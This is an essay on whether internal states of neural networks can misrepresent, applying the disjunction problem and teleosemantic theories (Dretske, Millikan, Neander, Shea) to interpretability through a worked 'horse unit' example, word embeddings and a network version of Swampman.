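# Misrepresentation inside neural networks, and how to identify it

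## What misrepresentation is, and how relabelling a state can remove any error

A representation misrepresents something when it represents it as being a way it is not. A fuel gauge that reads "full" when the tank is empty misrepresents the tank, and a person who mistakes a cow for a horse misrepresents the cow. Philosophers of mind have studied such mistakes for decades because they want to explain how a physical brain state can be about anything, and a theory on which brain states could never be wrong would leave out something central. The same puzzle arises for artificial neural networks, whose internal states researchers can inspect and measure. A network's output can be wrong, but it is much less clear whether a state in the middle of the network can be wrong too, and what evidence would show it.

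### Networks and their inner states

A neural network is a long calculation. It takes a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer contains many units, and each unit combines numbers from the previous layer into one new number. These new numbers are the network's activations for that input, and a unit "fires" when its activation is high. Adjustable numbers called weights determine how each unit combines its inputs. Engineers don't choose the weights by hand. They write a formula, called the loss, that measures how bad the network's outputs are, then run the network on many examples while a program adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the loss. Nobody assigns a function to the units in the middle layers. If one of them ends up firing mostly at horses, that is because doing so helped lower the loss or was a by-product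 of something that did.

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the activations stand for. They pick out a unit, or a direction in the space of activations (a fixed mixture of many units), and give it a label such as "horse". A unit or direction with such a label is called a feature. Researchers often also train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from the activations. A probe that works shows that the activations contain information about the property, but the rest of the network may not use that information. To find out whether it does, researchers use interventions, in which they change an activation while the network is running and see what changes afterwards.

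To say that an activation is wrong about something, we have to distinguish the state, what it means, and what it is being applied to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives an everyday example. Out of the corner of your eye, you see crumpled paper blowing in the wind as a cat slinking down the street. Your brain state is the vehicle, the physical thing that does the representing. Its content is *cat*. Its target, a term the entry takes from the philosopher Robert Cummins, is the paper, because the state is aimed at the paper on this occasion. The state misrepresents the paper because its content does not match its target. In a network that sorts photographs of animals, the vehicle might be the activation of one unit, the content *horse*, and the target whatever animal is in the photograph.

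The scheme includes a target because many states occur without error when the thing they are about is absent. Boghossian's example in *Naturalizing Content* is a thought about cows set off by a thought about platypuses. No cow is present, but nobody has made a mistake. Similarly, if a horse feature in a language model (a network that predicts text) becomes active while the model processes a paragraph about saddles, the feature is not necessarily in error, because it may not be classifying anything in the paragraph as a horse.

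### Four ways to fail

Suppose the animal network outputs "horse" for a photograph of a cow. A wrong output is the only kind of failure we can see from outside the network, and we can't tell from it what happened between the input and the output.

Perhaps nothing inside the network carries any information about the difference between horses and cows. The engineers might, for example, have shrunk the photographs so far that the difference disappeared. The output is then a guess, and the network has no representation of the difference that could be false. Or perhaps an inner unit with the content *cow* fired correctly, but the weights in a later layer wrongly turned its firing into the word "horse". Or perhaps a unit with the content *horse* fired in response to the cow, and every later layer processed that activation correctly. Only in this last case did a state inside the network misrepresent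 the animal.

A network can also give the right output when one of the states behind it is wrong. For example, a horse unit may fire in response to a cow, but a unit that responds to udders may outweigh it in the final layer, so the network still outputs "cow". Counting wrong outputs therefore doesn't give the number of wrong states. To count those, a researcher needs to know what each state means, which is hard to establish.

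### The disjunction problem

One simple theory is that a state means whatever causes it, as smoke means fire. Philosophers call this natural meaning, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* points out, it cannot be false. If Colleen's spots mean measles in this sense, then she has measles. But the sentence "Colleen has measles" keeps its meaning even if she isn't ill. Thoughts can also be false, so a theory that bases their content on natural meaning has to explain how error is possible.

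Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, stated the problem in the form philosophers still discuss. Suppose that symbols of type R represent situations of type S because S-situations cause Rs, but that situations of type T sometimes cause Rs too. The Rs caused by T should count as errors, since they mean S and S is not the case. But the theory ties meaning to correlation, and R correlates better with "S or T" than with S alone or T alone, so the theory implies that R means "S or T". When T causes an R, "S or T" is true, so the R is true as well and is no longer an error. Fodor describes this as a principle of charity built into causal theories, by which the interpreter takes a symbol to represent whatever it correlates with best. He still thought some kind of causal theory was the best hope available, and wanted its odd consequences in the open.

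His paper uses letters, but the argument is usually illustrated with a story about animals. The story comes up in a dialogue between John Wentworth and Steve Petersen in *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, where Petersen credits it to Fodor with a question mark. Someone looks out of the window at night, sees a cow and takes it for a horse. The cow has caused the person's mental symbol for horses to occur. If a symbol's causes determine its meaning, this symbol means *horse or cow at night*. The animal outside is a horse or a cow at night, so the person is right. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem because a disjunction is a compound of alternatives joined by "or".

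Cummins (1989), in *Covariance II*, summarizes the problem: "Misrepresentation is always upstaged by a redescription of the alleged content." Counting only reliable causes is meant to exclude the cow, whose route to the symbol seems a fluke, but Cummins gives two reasons why this fails. First, any cause becomes reliable once the circumstances are described in enough detail, because in exactly those circumstances it did produce the symbol. Second, some mistakes are regular. A person who takes every shrew for a mouse does so reliably, and a theory that counts reliable causes as part of the meaning must say that this person has never confused the two.

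Fred Dretske's theory of representation began from information and correlation, and Stich reports that he required any analysis of representation to support a plausible account of misrepresentation. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske remarked that unless a state has a determinate function, meaning some definite thing it is supposed to indicate, one can "always exonerate" a system of error by changing what it is supposed to be indicating. Buckner (2021), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, uses this remark to argue that a theory that leaves content unsettled is in some ways worse off than one with an implausible account of error, because without settled content there is nothing to be wrong about.

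Content can also be unsettled when none of the candidates contains an "or". Buckner describes a state that guides a bird's feeding movements and correlates to differing degrees with houseflies, flies, prey, and small dark moving specks. When the bird pecks at a drifting bit of soot, the state is wrong if it means *fly* but right if it means *small dark moving speck*. Philosophers call content indeterminate when the facts that are supposed to fix it fit several candidates equally well. The number of mistakes is then indeterminate too.

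### The horse unit

The choice of content can change how many errors we count, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose we run 1,000 photographs through the animal network, 400 of horses, 500 of cows by day and 100 of cows at night, and record one unit from the middle of the network. The unit fires on 380 of the horses, 5 of the cows by day and 80 of the cows at night. A miss is a photograph that falls under the unit's content but doesn't make the unit fire, and a false alarm is one that makes the unit fire but doesn't fall under its content.

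| What the unit supposedly means | Misses | False alarms | Errors in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| horse | 20 | 85 | 105 |
| horse or cow at night | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| whatever makes it fire | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The activations are the same in every row. If the unit means *horse*, its responses to the 80 cows at night are errors, and they make up most of its total. If it means *horse or cow at night*, those 80 responses are correct, but the unit has 20 new misses for the cows at night on which it did not fire. If it means whatever makes it fire, its content is in effect a list of 465 photographs and it makes no errors, but the same would be true of any unit, even a broken one.

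Someone who applies Fodor's principle of charity will prefer each row of the table to the one above it, because the correlation between the unit's firing and the supposed content rises from 0.79 for *horse* to 0.91 for *horse or cow at night* and exactly 1 for the last row. Choosing the content that fits best therefore means choosing the reading that counts the fewest of the unit's responses as errors.

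Counting misses as errors assumes that the unit's silence represents something like *no horse here*. If a silent unit instead represents nothing, the error counts fall to 85, 5 and 0, and their order stays the same.

Broader contents do not always remove more errors. Read as *horse or cow*, the unit never gives a false alarm, because every photograph in the set shows one or the other, but it misses 535 animals. This matters for Dretske's early, stricter version of the theory, which, as Buckner describes it, required perfect correlation, meaning that whatever the state indicates must be the case whenever the state occurs. Of the photographs that make the unit fire, only 82 per cent show a horse and 99 per cent show a horse or a cow at night, so both of these sensible readings fail. The two readings that pass are *horse or cow* and the list of 465 photographs, which no one would take seriously.

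The result also depends on what the researcher recorded. Suppose the photographs came without any record of the time of day. Of the remaining readings, *horse* fits best, with 105 errors compared with 535 for *horse or cow*, so a researcher looking for the best fit will report a horse unit with 85 false alarms. If a colleague then adds a column for day and night, the best fit becomes *horse or cow at night*, and 80 of the 85 false alarms no longer count as errors, although the network has not changed.

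We could prefer simple contents and penalize a reading for every extra clause. This rules out the list of 465 photographs, but the choice between the first two rows depends on the size of the penalty. Adding "or cow at night" removes 60 errors. If the penalty for a clause equals 50 errors, the unit means *horse or cow at night*; if it equals 70, the unit means *horse* and is wrong 105 times. The penalty may suit a researcher who wants short labels, but it would need further justification before we could use it to decide whether the network had made a mistake.

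### Why interpretability researchers meet the same problem

Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, and Petersen, a philosopher, wrote their dialogue to bring this difficulty to people who study networks. Wentworth opens by claiming that philosophers and interpretability researchers are doing basically the same thing. Philosophers ask what a lump of matter represents, and interpretability researchers ask the same about activations and weights. Both groups began with correlation and related notions. Petersen notes that the problem already arises with the neuroscientists' "Halle Berry neuron", a cell that responds to pictures of the actress. It would presumably also respond to a good impersonator, and its statistics alone can't establish whether that response is an error or whether the cell has correctly detected "the actress or an impersonator".

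Wentworth's example is a network that cleans up noisy images. Suppose it contains an activation pattern for horses, and that a noisy picture of a cow at night activates this pattern, so the network restores the picture as a horse. A standard way to find a horse pattern is to look for one that is active if and only if horses are involved. The real horse pattern fails this test because it is sometimes active when it should not be. It will probably look polysemantic, the field's word for a unit or direction that seems to have several meanings at once. But in this scenario the pattern has only one meaning, and it looks polysemantic because it is sometimes wrong.

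The horse unit shows how easily this could happen. A researcher who collects the photographs on which the unit fires will find horses and dark pictures of cows, and label it "horse / cow at night". That label accurately summarises the firings, but it also turns 80 possible mistakes into correct responses without the researcher having to decide anything. If the researcher instead compares the firings with labels for *horse*, they agree 89.5 per cent of the time, and the other 10.5 per cent could be the unit's errors or a sign that *horse* was the wrong label.

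Wentworth offers the scenario as a hypothetical and warns that it probably oversimplifies. It is not evidence that polysemantic units in real networks usually represent one thing and sometimes misrepresent other things as that thing. Some surely don't. If a unit fired at both horses and French tax law, it would be hard to describe it as a horse unit that sometimes misrepresents tax law as a horse. Cows at night are a better candidate for misrepresentation because they look like horses in the dark, but that resemblance is only a hint. It would be stronger evidence if later layers treated the cow as a horse, as they do in Wentworth's example, and researchers can test this by intervention.

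The opposite danger is that a researcher attached to the label "horse" can attribute every awkward photograph to an error by the unit, so that no photograph ever counts against the label. In Buckner's example, a physicist who found an electron that failed to attract a positive charge would doubt the theory that electrons are negatively charged, rather than say that the electron had made a mistake. But a concept of apples can remain a concept of apples even if its owner sometimes applies it to wax fruit. This tolerance makes room for error, but it also lets a researcher protect a wrong label. The unit's responses to the 80 cows at night could be mistakes by the network or evidence that the researcher has mislabelled the unit, and the number of firings is the same either way.

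Petersen also asks whose standard makes a representation wrong. When an image classifier labels a raccoon as a cat, people call it wrong because they wanted a cat classifier. He compares this to a false sentence in Wikipedia, which misrepresents only by way of the people who write and read it. The philosophers wanted a stricter account, on which a state can be wrong by its own standard, without an interpreter to supply one. Whether anything in a network meets that demand is an open question. Networks may have only the standards people apply to them, but those standards at least do not change to fit each new firing.

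Any answer has to do at least that. Boghossian says a causal theory must pick out which of the regularities governing a symbol's occurrence fixes its meaning, without using notions that already presuppose meaning. The symbol can then be false when something else causes it. Teleosemantics, the family of theories that appeal to what a state or its surrounding system is for, draws on the example of organs such as the heart, whose function is to pump blood even when it fails to do so. Other theories appeal to different facts, and the *Causal Theories* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no agreed solution; the recurring complaint is that the proposals covertly rely on meaning. For the horse unit, an answer would have to name some fact, other than its score on the 1,000 photographs, that settles whether its content includes cows at night, and settles this before anyone looks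 at how the unit responded to the particular cow in question.

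## Content fixed by training history

Teleosemanticists look for that fact in the past. On their usual account of function, a heart is for pumping blood because earlier hearts pumped blood, which helped their owners survive and have offspring with hearts. Earlier hearts also made a thumping noise, but the noise didn't help their owners survive or reproduce, so making it is not a heart's function. Inner states might work the same way. If a state's past settles its function, and its function settles its meaning, then a cow that sets off a horse state tonight cannot change that state's meaning, because it cannot change the state's past.

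According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many teleosemanticists count learning, conditioning and the spread of cultural habits as selection, alongside evolution over millions of years. Garson has proposed that selection can also occur without reproduction, as long as some things persist while others disappear. Applying teleosemantics to neural networks requires this broader definition, because their weights persist or change but don't reproduce.

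### How learning recruits an indicator

Dretske's theory starts from indication, the perfect correlation of his early work. The correlation has to hold only under certain background conditions. In a neighbourhood where only people ring doorbells, a ringing bell indicates that someone is at the door. If people began making doorbells out of nuts, and squirrels began to ring them, the bell would stop indicating this. A state can't indicate something false, so Dretske proposed that a representation is a state with the *function* of indicating something. It can misrepresent because it can fail to perform that function.

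Learning can give a state such a function. A young bird might have an inner state that occurs whenever a striped beetle is in view. At first the state has no effect on what the bird eats. After a few beetles have made the bird sick, the state starts making it turn away. The state gained this control because it indicated striped beetles. In Dretske's terms, learning has recruited the state as an indicator of them.

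Suppose that a month later the bird turns away from a scrap of striped paper. Dretske called the paper the triggering cause, because it sets the process off. The structuring cause is whatever arranged the bird's brain so that this state produces this movement, which here is the earlier beetles and the state's correlation with them. Similarly, a hand on a switch triggers a light, while the electrician's wiring explains why that switch works that lamp. Dretske held that content comes from the structuring cause rather than from triggering causes, as in the simple causal theory. The paper played no part in the bird's learning, so the state still means *striped beetle* and the bird has made a mistake.

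Dretske himself used bacteria to illustrate a difficulty. Oxygen poisons some ocean bacteria, and tiny magnets inside them steer them down towards oxygen-free sediment. A bar magnet held nearby makes them swim upwards and die. This seems to be a natural case of misrepresentation if the magnets' function is to indicate where the oxygen-free sediment is. But their function may instead be to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, which they did correctly. The same history supports both descriptions, because the bacteria found the sediment by following the field.

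Dretske first tried to rule out nearby signals as the content by requiring that a creature be able to learn any number of new ways to detect the same distant thing. No fixed list of nearby signals could then replace the distant thing as the content. Loewer objected that the list is complete once the creature dies, because learning ends then. The objection is stronger for networks, because engineers usually freeze the weights when training stops. Dretske later stopped treating this ability to learn as necessary for having content at all.

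### Consumers and producers

Ruth Millikan's influential version of teleosemantics starts from the systems that use a state, which she calls its consumers. In a neural network, these are the downstream layers. To find the state's content, we look at past occasions when its consumers did something useful and so helped systems of their kind survive, and ask what had to be true of the world for the state to help. For example, when a beaver splashes its tail, other beavers dive. Diving helps only if there is danger, so the splash means danger. The splash must have coincided with danger often enough for diving to help beavers survive, but it need not be reliable.

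The standard test case is a frog that flicks its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. Flicking fed the frog's ancestors only when the tongue hit food, so on Millikan's theory the internal state that causes the flick means *frog food*. If the frog flicks at a pellet from an air gun, it has misrepresented the pellet as frog food.

Millikan requires a state's content to be something that varies along with the state. This rules out oxygen and gravity, which the frog's ancestors also needed, because they were there whatever the frog's brain was doing. The same requirement works for a network. The horse unit helped only when the power was on, but so did every other unit, so none of them means *the power is on*.

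Karen Neander starts instead from the system that produces the state. Such a system can have the function of responding to something, where responding means being caused by that thing to change in a certain way. Selection can only favour responses that a system actually makes, and frogs' eyes responded to small, dark, moving things, not to nutritional value. On Neander's theory, the state therefore means "small, dark, moving thing", and the frog that flicks at a pellet has represented it correctly. Frogs can still be wrong. A frog with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or its own legs.

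Neander also has to explain why the state doesn't represent a pattern of light on the retina, since the frog responds to that too. She answers that the visual system responds to the light as a means of responding to the moving thing, not the other way round.

Pietroski's story of the kimu shows how much these theories differ. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause. These kimu enjoy the state, so every morning they climb a hill to look at something red. Their predators, the snorf, hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads because the climbers escape. Millikan accepts that on her theory the state means something like *fewer snorf this way*, while on Neander's it means *red*. If we plant a red flag among the snorf, the kimu will walk up to it and die. On Millikan's theory, their brain state misrepresents where the snorf are,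 but on Neander's it correctly represents the flag's colour.

Nicholas Shea's version, varitel semantics, fits artificial systems more easily. It starts from the task a system performs and the process that stabilised its performance, such as natural selection or learning from feedback. The content of an inner state is the condition in the world it correlates with, when that correlation directly explains how the system succeeds at the task. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) recommends this approach for language models because it lets function come from learning and design as well as from evolution.

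### Training as selection

Training gives a network a past of the right general kind. To see how, take a simplified animal network in which only the horse unit affects the output. Call its activation *a*. The final layer multiplies *a* by a weight *w* and converts the result into a probability *p* that the photograph's label is "horse":

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−wa))

The loss is −ln p if the label is "horse" and −ln(1 − p) if it is "cow". If *w* is 2 and the unit is silent (a = 0), *p* is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69 for either label. When the unit fires (a = 1), *p* rises to 0.88, and the loss falls to 0.13 if the label is "horse" but rises to 2.13 if it is "cow".

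Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts the weights using the slope of the loss, and only photographs in the training set contribute to it. The slope with respect to *a* is w(p − y), where *y* is 1 for the label "horse" and 0 for "cow". When the unit fires at a photograph labeled "horse", the slope is −0.24. More activation would lower the loss, so the training program adjusts the weights leading into the unit to make it fire more strongly at that photograph. If the label is "cow", the slope is 1.76, and the program adjusts those weights to make the unit fire less strongly.

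After thousands of training steps, the weights have their values partly because the unit tended to fire in response to horses and this lowered the loss. A teleosemanticist can then say that training kept the response because it carried information about horses, just as natural selection kept hearts because they pumped blood.

Goldstein and Levinstein make this argument for language models in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* They hold that the function of an arrangement of weights depends on its role in reducing the loss, and that arrangements which reduce prediction error tend to persist, as useful biological traits do. The crucial disanalogy, in their view, is that mutations are random, whereas gradient descent changes weights in the direction that lowers the loss. They argue that this difference does not matter for teleosemantics, because both processes create a goal and a distinction between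 normal and abnormal pursuit of it. This seems right, since none of the theories above uses the randomness of mutation to fix content, and Dretske's relies on learning, which is not random mutation either.

However, they claim only that teleosemantics is broadly compatible with representation in AI systems. To establish what a particular activation means, we would also have to show that training kept it because it carried one piece of information rather than another. Some units may be by-products, like the heart's thump. Suppose a probe can read the time of day from the animal network's middle layer, but no later layer has ever used it. Then carrying this information never lowered the loss, and we have no reason from the training history to say that anything in the layer represents it.

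Language models are trained on text to predict the next word. In an earlier version of the paper, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) suggest that tracking the world may be an efficient way to do this. For example, some grasp of physics helps a model predict the words of a physics textbook. It is harder to determine whether training on text actually selects for truth.

*The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics* (Hundertmark, 2023) lists the complaint that if history fixes contents, they are impossible to know, because nobody knows the relevant history. This complaint applies less to networks than to frogs. Nobody can watch ancestral frogs feed, but engineers who have kept their training data and saved copies of the weights at intervals can check whether a unit's firing at a certain kind of photograph raised or lowered the loss, and can rerun the training without those photographs.

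### Three histories for the horse unit

On a history-based theory, whether the horse unit made an error each of the 80 times it fired at cows at night depends on the photographs and labels the engineers used in training.

Suppose the training set contained 400 horses and 100 cows at night, all correctly labeled, and the unit fired at every one. With the numbers above, each firing at a horse lowered the loss by 0.57 compared with not firing, and each firing at a cow raised it by 1.43. In total, firing at horses lowered the loss by about 226 and firing at cows raised it by about 143. Training could well keep such a unit, especially if dark photographs gave the earlier layers little information. It would keep the unit because it fired at horses, even though it also fired at cows, so the unit's content is *horse* and firing at a cow at night is an error.

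This is the best case for teleosemantics. Fodor's principle of charity favoured *horse or cow at night*, but the training history gives us a reason to reject that reading even before we look at the unit's response to a new photograph.

Now suppose the engineers used no photographs of cows at night. Every firing that lowered the loss was a response to a horse, and every horse also belongs to the category "horse or cow at night". The loss would have been the same whether the unit's function was to detect horses or to detect members of that wider category, so training selected both functions equally. Fodor raised the same objection about frogs. If all the flies in the frog's habitat were small, dark, moving things, and all the small, dark, moving things there were flies, then snapping at flies was exactly as useful as snapping at small, dark, moving things.

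Teleosemanticists usually reply that selection *for* a property is a causal matter. Hearts thump whenever they pump, but they were selected for pumping because only the pumping helped the organism. Similarly, responding to cows at night never lowered the loss during training, so on this view cows at night are not part of the unit's content. This reply rules out the content *horse or cow at night*, but it doesn't rule out *animal with a horse's outline*. All the horses in the training set had roughly that outline, and the unit got the labels right by responding to it. If that is the unit's content, the unit makes no error when it responds to a cow that has this outline in the dark. Millikan's theory favours a content closer to *horse*, while Neander's favours the outline.

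In the third history, the annotators who labelled the training photographs also mistook cows for horses in the dark and labelled them all "horse". Firing at a cow at night now lowered the loss by 0.57, as much as firing at a horse did. Under the theory, the unit therefore seems to be correct when it repeats the annotators' mistake. The 80 firings count as correct, and the unit's errors include its failures to fire at the 20 other cows at night.

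A defender could accept this and say that the annotators were wrong about the cows but the unit wasn't, because its only function was to match their labels. That is consistent, but it is unlikely to satisfy a farmer who bought the network to count horses. The farmer would want to appeal to what the engineers intended the labels to record, which is a different source of function from training.

Real annotators are more likely to get some labels wrong than all of them. When *w* is 2, firing at cows at night lowers the total loss, compared with not firing, only if more than about 72 per cent of those cows are labelled "horse". With a smaller *w*, the threshold is closer to 50 per cent. If content follows the balance of gains and losses, then whether the unit misrepresents a cow can depend on the size of a weight in a later layer. It's hard to see why that weight should affect what the unit means.

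### Dretske's dilemma

Buckner argues that Dretske's theory faces a dilemma about how closely a state must correlate with its content during learning. If the correlation must be perfect, learning fixes the content but leaves almost no room for error. If it can be looser, errors are possible but learning no longer fixes the content.

On the strict version, the bird's state must never occur without a striped beetle while the bird is learning. The bird can make mistakes only afterwards or in a different environment. Fodor doubted that real learning often meets this condition. The horse unit whose training data included correctly labelled cows at night doesn't meet it, because the unit fired at those cows throughout training. It therefore never indicated horses in Dretske's sense and can't have the function of indicating them. Even a perfect correlation may not settle the content. If the training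 set had no cows at night, the unit's firing could correlate perfectly with both *horse* and *horse or cow at night*.

If we relax the rule to accept correlations that hold, say, at least four times out of five, then both *horse* (82 per cent) and *horse or cow at night* (99 per cent) qualify on the test photographs, and the disjunction problem returns.

Dretske could appeal to his background conditions. Perhaps the unit indicates horses in good light, and indication doesn't have to hold in the dark. But we would need to specify those conditions without choosing them to suit the answer. Someone who already believes the unit means *horse* will naturally exclude photographs taken at night, but someone who believes it means *horse or cow at night* has no reason to.

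Millikan and Neander avoid the dilemma because neither requires a state to have been reliable. The horse unit in the first history was unreliable all along, but we could still say what it was for based on which firings lowered the loss, regardless of how often the unit was right. To apply either theory, we must also specify exactly which condition made those firings useful, and Millikan and Neander give different answers for the frog.

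### Whether the frog's content has to be definite

Neander pointed out that the frog's eye detects small, dark, moving things *in order to* detect flies, and detects flies in order to get food. All of these helped the frog, so the fact that selection is causal doesn't determine which one the frog's state represents. Philosophers call contents near the detecting end of this series "low" and those near the useful end "high". Martínez describes the choice as a trade-off, in which a lower content makes the state true more often when it occurs but makes a true state worth less to the frog.

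A historical theory of content can easily place it too far from the senses or too close to them. Neander objects to Millikan's theory using the example of a male hoverfly that chases females. The male passes on his genes only if the female he catches is fertile and lives long enough to lay eggs. If his state means whatever success required, he has misrepresented a female that a bat is about to eat. Neander's own theory risks the opposite problem, that his state represents only patterns of light, and several critics think her means-and-ends clause doesn't prevent this.

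Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, proposes that we stop looking for the single right answer. Words such as "bald" are vague but still meaningful. It isn't settled how much hair a bald man may have, but it would be wrong to call a man with a full head of hair bald. Similarly, the candidate contents of the frog's state form a short, orderly series from *small, dark, moving thing* to *frog food*, which doesn't include air-gun pellets or helicopters. Bergman contrasts this with a problem that Kripke drew from Wittgenstein, in which a speaker's past use of a word fits any future use, and which would destroy meaning.

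Bergman also argues that the indeterminacy is real. Philosophers disagree about which content a good theory should give the frog, even before they compare theories. Some favour *food* because it makes sense of what the frog does, while others favour *small, dark, moving thing* because it reflects what the frog can tell apart. Bergman thinks the best explanation is that the state has several contents, each useful for explaining something different, and that philosophers are only disagreeing about which to call "the" content.

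This is a good defence of teleosemantics, but it helps less with counting errors. The horse unit has a similar series of candidate contents, perhaps from *horse's outline* through *horse* to *photograph with the label "horse"*. On any of these, the unit is wrong if it fires at a picture of a brick wall. But whether it is wrong about the cows at night, which make up most of the cases we wanted to settle, depends on which candidate we choose. On Bergman's view, a single firing could be right about the outline and wrong about the horse. We could still report errors, but only relative to a content that we name.

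Bergman argues that states which take part in inference, such as human beliefs, can have definite contents even on a simple teleosemantic theory. The argument may apply to some states in networks, but a unit that passes one number to the next layer is more like the frog's state.

### What a word embedding could be wrong about

The three histories suggest that a network's states tend to be about whatever made its outputs succeed in training, which for a language model is text. Mallory's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* works this out in detail for one word-embedding algorithm. A word embedding is a list of numbers that stands for a word inside a language program. An abstract of an earlier talk, published by Umeå University, identifies the algorithm as Word2Vec. Tomáš Mikolov introduced Word2Vec in 2013, and it is much simpler than a modern language model.

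One common form of Word2Vec scores a pair of words by multiplying their lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. The higher the score, the higher the probability the program assigns to the two words occurring near each other. Training raises the score for pairs that occur near each other in the text and lowers it for pairs chosen at random. The list for "horse" ends up scoring high with the lists for "saddle" and "gallop" because high scores for those pairs lowered the loss.

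Mallory applies Millikan's theory to this process. The consumer is the part of the program that makes the predictions, and it succeeds when words appear in the contexts that their embeddings lead it to predict. Mallory concludes that the descriptive contents of embeddings are facts about the contexts in which words appear. The content of the embedding for "horse" is therefore about the word "horse" and need not involve horses.

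Mallory also classifies embeddings as "pushmi-pullyu" representations, Millikan's term for states that both describe and direct. For example, a beaver's splash means both that there is danger and that other beavers should dive. An embedding describes a word's contexts and also guides the program's predictions.

Suppose the training text is full of fairy tales in which horses lay eggs. The embedding for "horse" will then have a high score with "eggs". If the embedding represents only the contexts in which the word appears, that score is correct, and the embedding has no content about horses that could be false, although anyone who relies on it for zoology will be misled.

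Word2Vec can still be wrong about words. If a word occurs only three times in the training text, training barely changes its numbers from their random starting values, so the word may get high scores with words that never appear near it. This would be a true misrepresentation, because it has a definite content that doesn't fit the facts. Unlike the horse unit, which may be right about one photograph and wrong about the next, Word2Vec gives a word the same numbers every time, so a mistake about a word's contexts stays until someone retrains the program.

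It is less clear which contexts the embedding has to match. An embedding trained on 1990s newspapers might link "tweet" only to birds. That is correct if the embedding has to match the training text, but now wrong if it has to match how people use the word in general. The training text is the better candidate because only it affected the loss, but the two were similar enough at the time for training to succeed by either standard. The horse unit's content was similarly undetermined because its training set had no cows at night.

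### A network with no history

Landau and Keren argue that any theory which grounds content *solely* in evolutionary history will "struggle" to account for what language models represent, since nobody thinks these models evolved biologically. This is true, but many teleosemanticists also accept learning as a form of selection, and Goldstein and Levinstein's argument gives them a way to include training. The objection Landau and Keren use to illustrate the problem is more serious, because it would apply to training as well.

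Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, produces an exact physical duplicate of him. This Swampman talks and acts as Davidson would, but he has no past. On a history-based theory, no part of him has a function, so he has no beliefs, true or false.

A network version is easy to describe, if absurdly unlikely. Someone fills an untrained network with random weights, and they happen to match those of the trained animal network digit for digit. Both networks now have the same activations for every photograph. When they see a cow at night, the horse unit in the trained network misrepresents it, while the same unit in the lucky network is neither right nor wrong. (An ordinary copy of the trained network is a different case. It has those weights because the original worked, so it can inherit the original's history.)

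Some philosophers argue that science should classify things by what they can do, and the two networks can do the same things. A researcher with only the weights could not tell them apart, and any explanation of how a photograph led to an output would be the same for both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry answers that biology doesn't classify things this way. If we classified kidneys by what they can do, we would include Swampman's and exclude those of many people on dialysis.

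Dretske replied by questioning the intuition itself. He imagined that a storm in a junkyard happens to assemble a duplicate of his old Toyota Tercel, except that the needle on its "fuel gauge" doesn't move with the level in its "tank". Nobody designed the gauge to measure anything, so there is nothing it has failed to do, although we are tempted to call it broken. Perhaps there is likewise nothing that Swampman's thoughts have failed to do.

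People resist this partly because Swampman would seem to be conscious. If he has a sensation of red, then surely something seems red to him, and that looks like a state with content. The horse unit gives us no such reason, so the claim that the lucky network represents nothing is odd but much easier to accept.

On Shea's theory, as Landau and Keren describe it, Swampman lacks settled contents only at first. He acquires them as he deals with his surroundings and learns from feedback. The lucky network could acquire contents in the same way if someone continued to train it. If its weights were frozen, it could not learn from feedback, so on this theory it would have to gain its functions some other way, perhaps through people continuing to use it because it works.

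Others would drop the requirement of a real history. The forum post *Teleosemantics & Swampman* defends a version on which Swampman's thoughts have meaning because we can understand them well as optimised to match the world, whether or not anything optimised them. The philosophers Timothy Schroeder and Bence Nanay have developed theories with a similar aim. Schroeder bases functions on self-regulation, so a state represents prey if the system that produces it is set up to correct it when it fails to match the prey. For Nanay, functions depend on present benefit, and a state represents something if carrying information about it *would* contribute to the organism's fitness.

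Hundertmark argues that all such theories face a dilemma because they rely on dispositions, which are facts about what a system would do in certain conditions. A sugar cube wrapped in cling film won't dissolve in water, but it is still soluble because it would dissolve under standard conditions. For a system's dispositions, the relevant conditions could be its actual body and surroundings or standard ones. If they are the actual ones, an animal's states lose their contents as soon as it is injured or its circumstances turn bad, which is implausible. If they are standard ones, something has to determine what is standard. Hundertmark thinks the most plausible candidates are design and past selection, which would make content depend on history after all.

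The dilemma applies to the lucky network too. Suppose its horse unit means *horse* because firing at horses would help the network give the right output. If a fault in the final layer swaps the words "horse" and "cow", firing at horses no longer helps, so the unit would lose its content because of damage elsewhere. We could say instead that firing at horses would help if the final layer were working properly. For the trained network, the standard for working properly could be the layer as training left it or what the engineers built it to do, but the lucky network's final layer has never had such a standard.

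## Content fixed by the purposes of designers and users

The lucky network had no standard for working properly because nobody had trained it. But suppose a farmer finds it and uses it to count horses. Most people would then say that it is supposed to count horses, and that it goes wrong when it counts a cow. We judge other artefacts the same way. A fuel gauge is supposed to show how much fuel is in the tank because people build and read gauges for that purpose, and a driver can tell that the needle is stuck without knowing anything about the gauge's history.

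Iwan Williams's abstract *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, written for the philosophy and psychology conference ESPP (2026), extends this judgement to the parts inside a network. An etiological function is one that comes from a thing's causal history. Williams defines a deployment function differently: an AI system has a deployment function to do something if people design, deploy or use it for that purpose. If a company deploys a chatbot to answer factual questions, answering them is its function, even if the engineers trained it only to predict the next piece of text.

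### From the whole system to its parts

A function for the whole system determines only which outputs are wrong. A state in the middle of the network can be wrong only if that part of the network has a function too. In an ordinary machine, the designer supplies the part's function. The engineer who puts a float in a fuel tank intends it to rise and fall with the fuel. But nobody put the horse unit in the animal network, and the engineers may not know it exists. As Williams reports, Hurshman argued in *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* (2024) that the parts of such networks have no functions based on intentions, because engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how the parts work.

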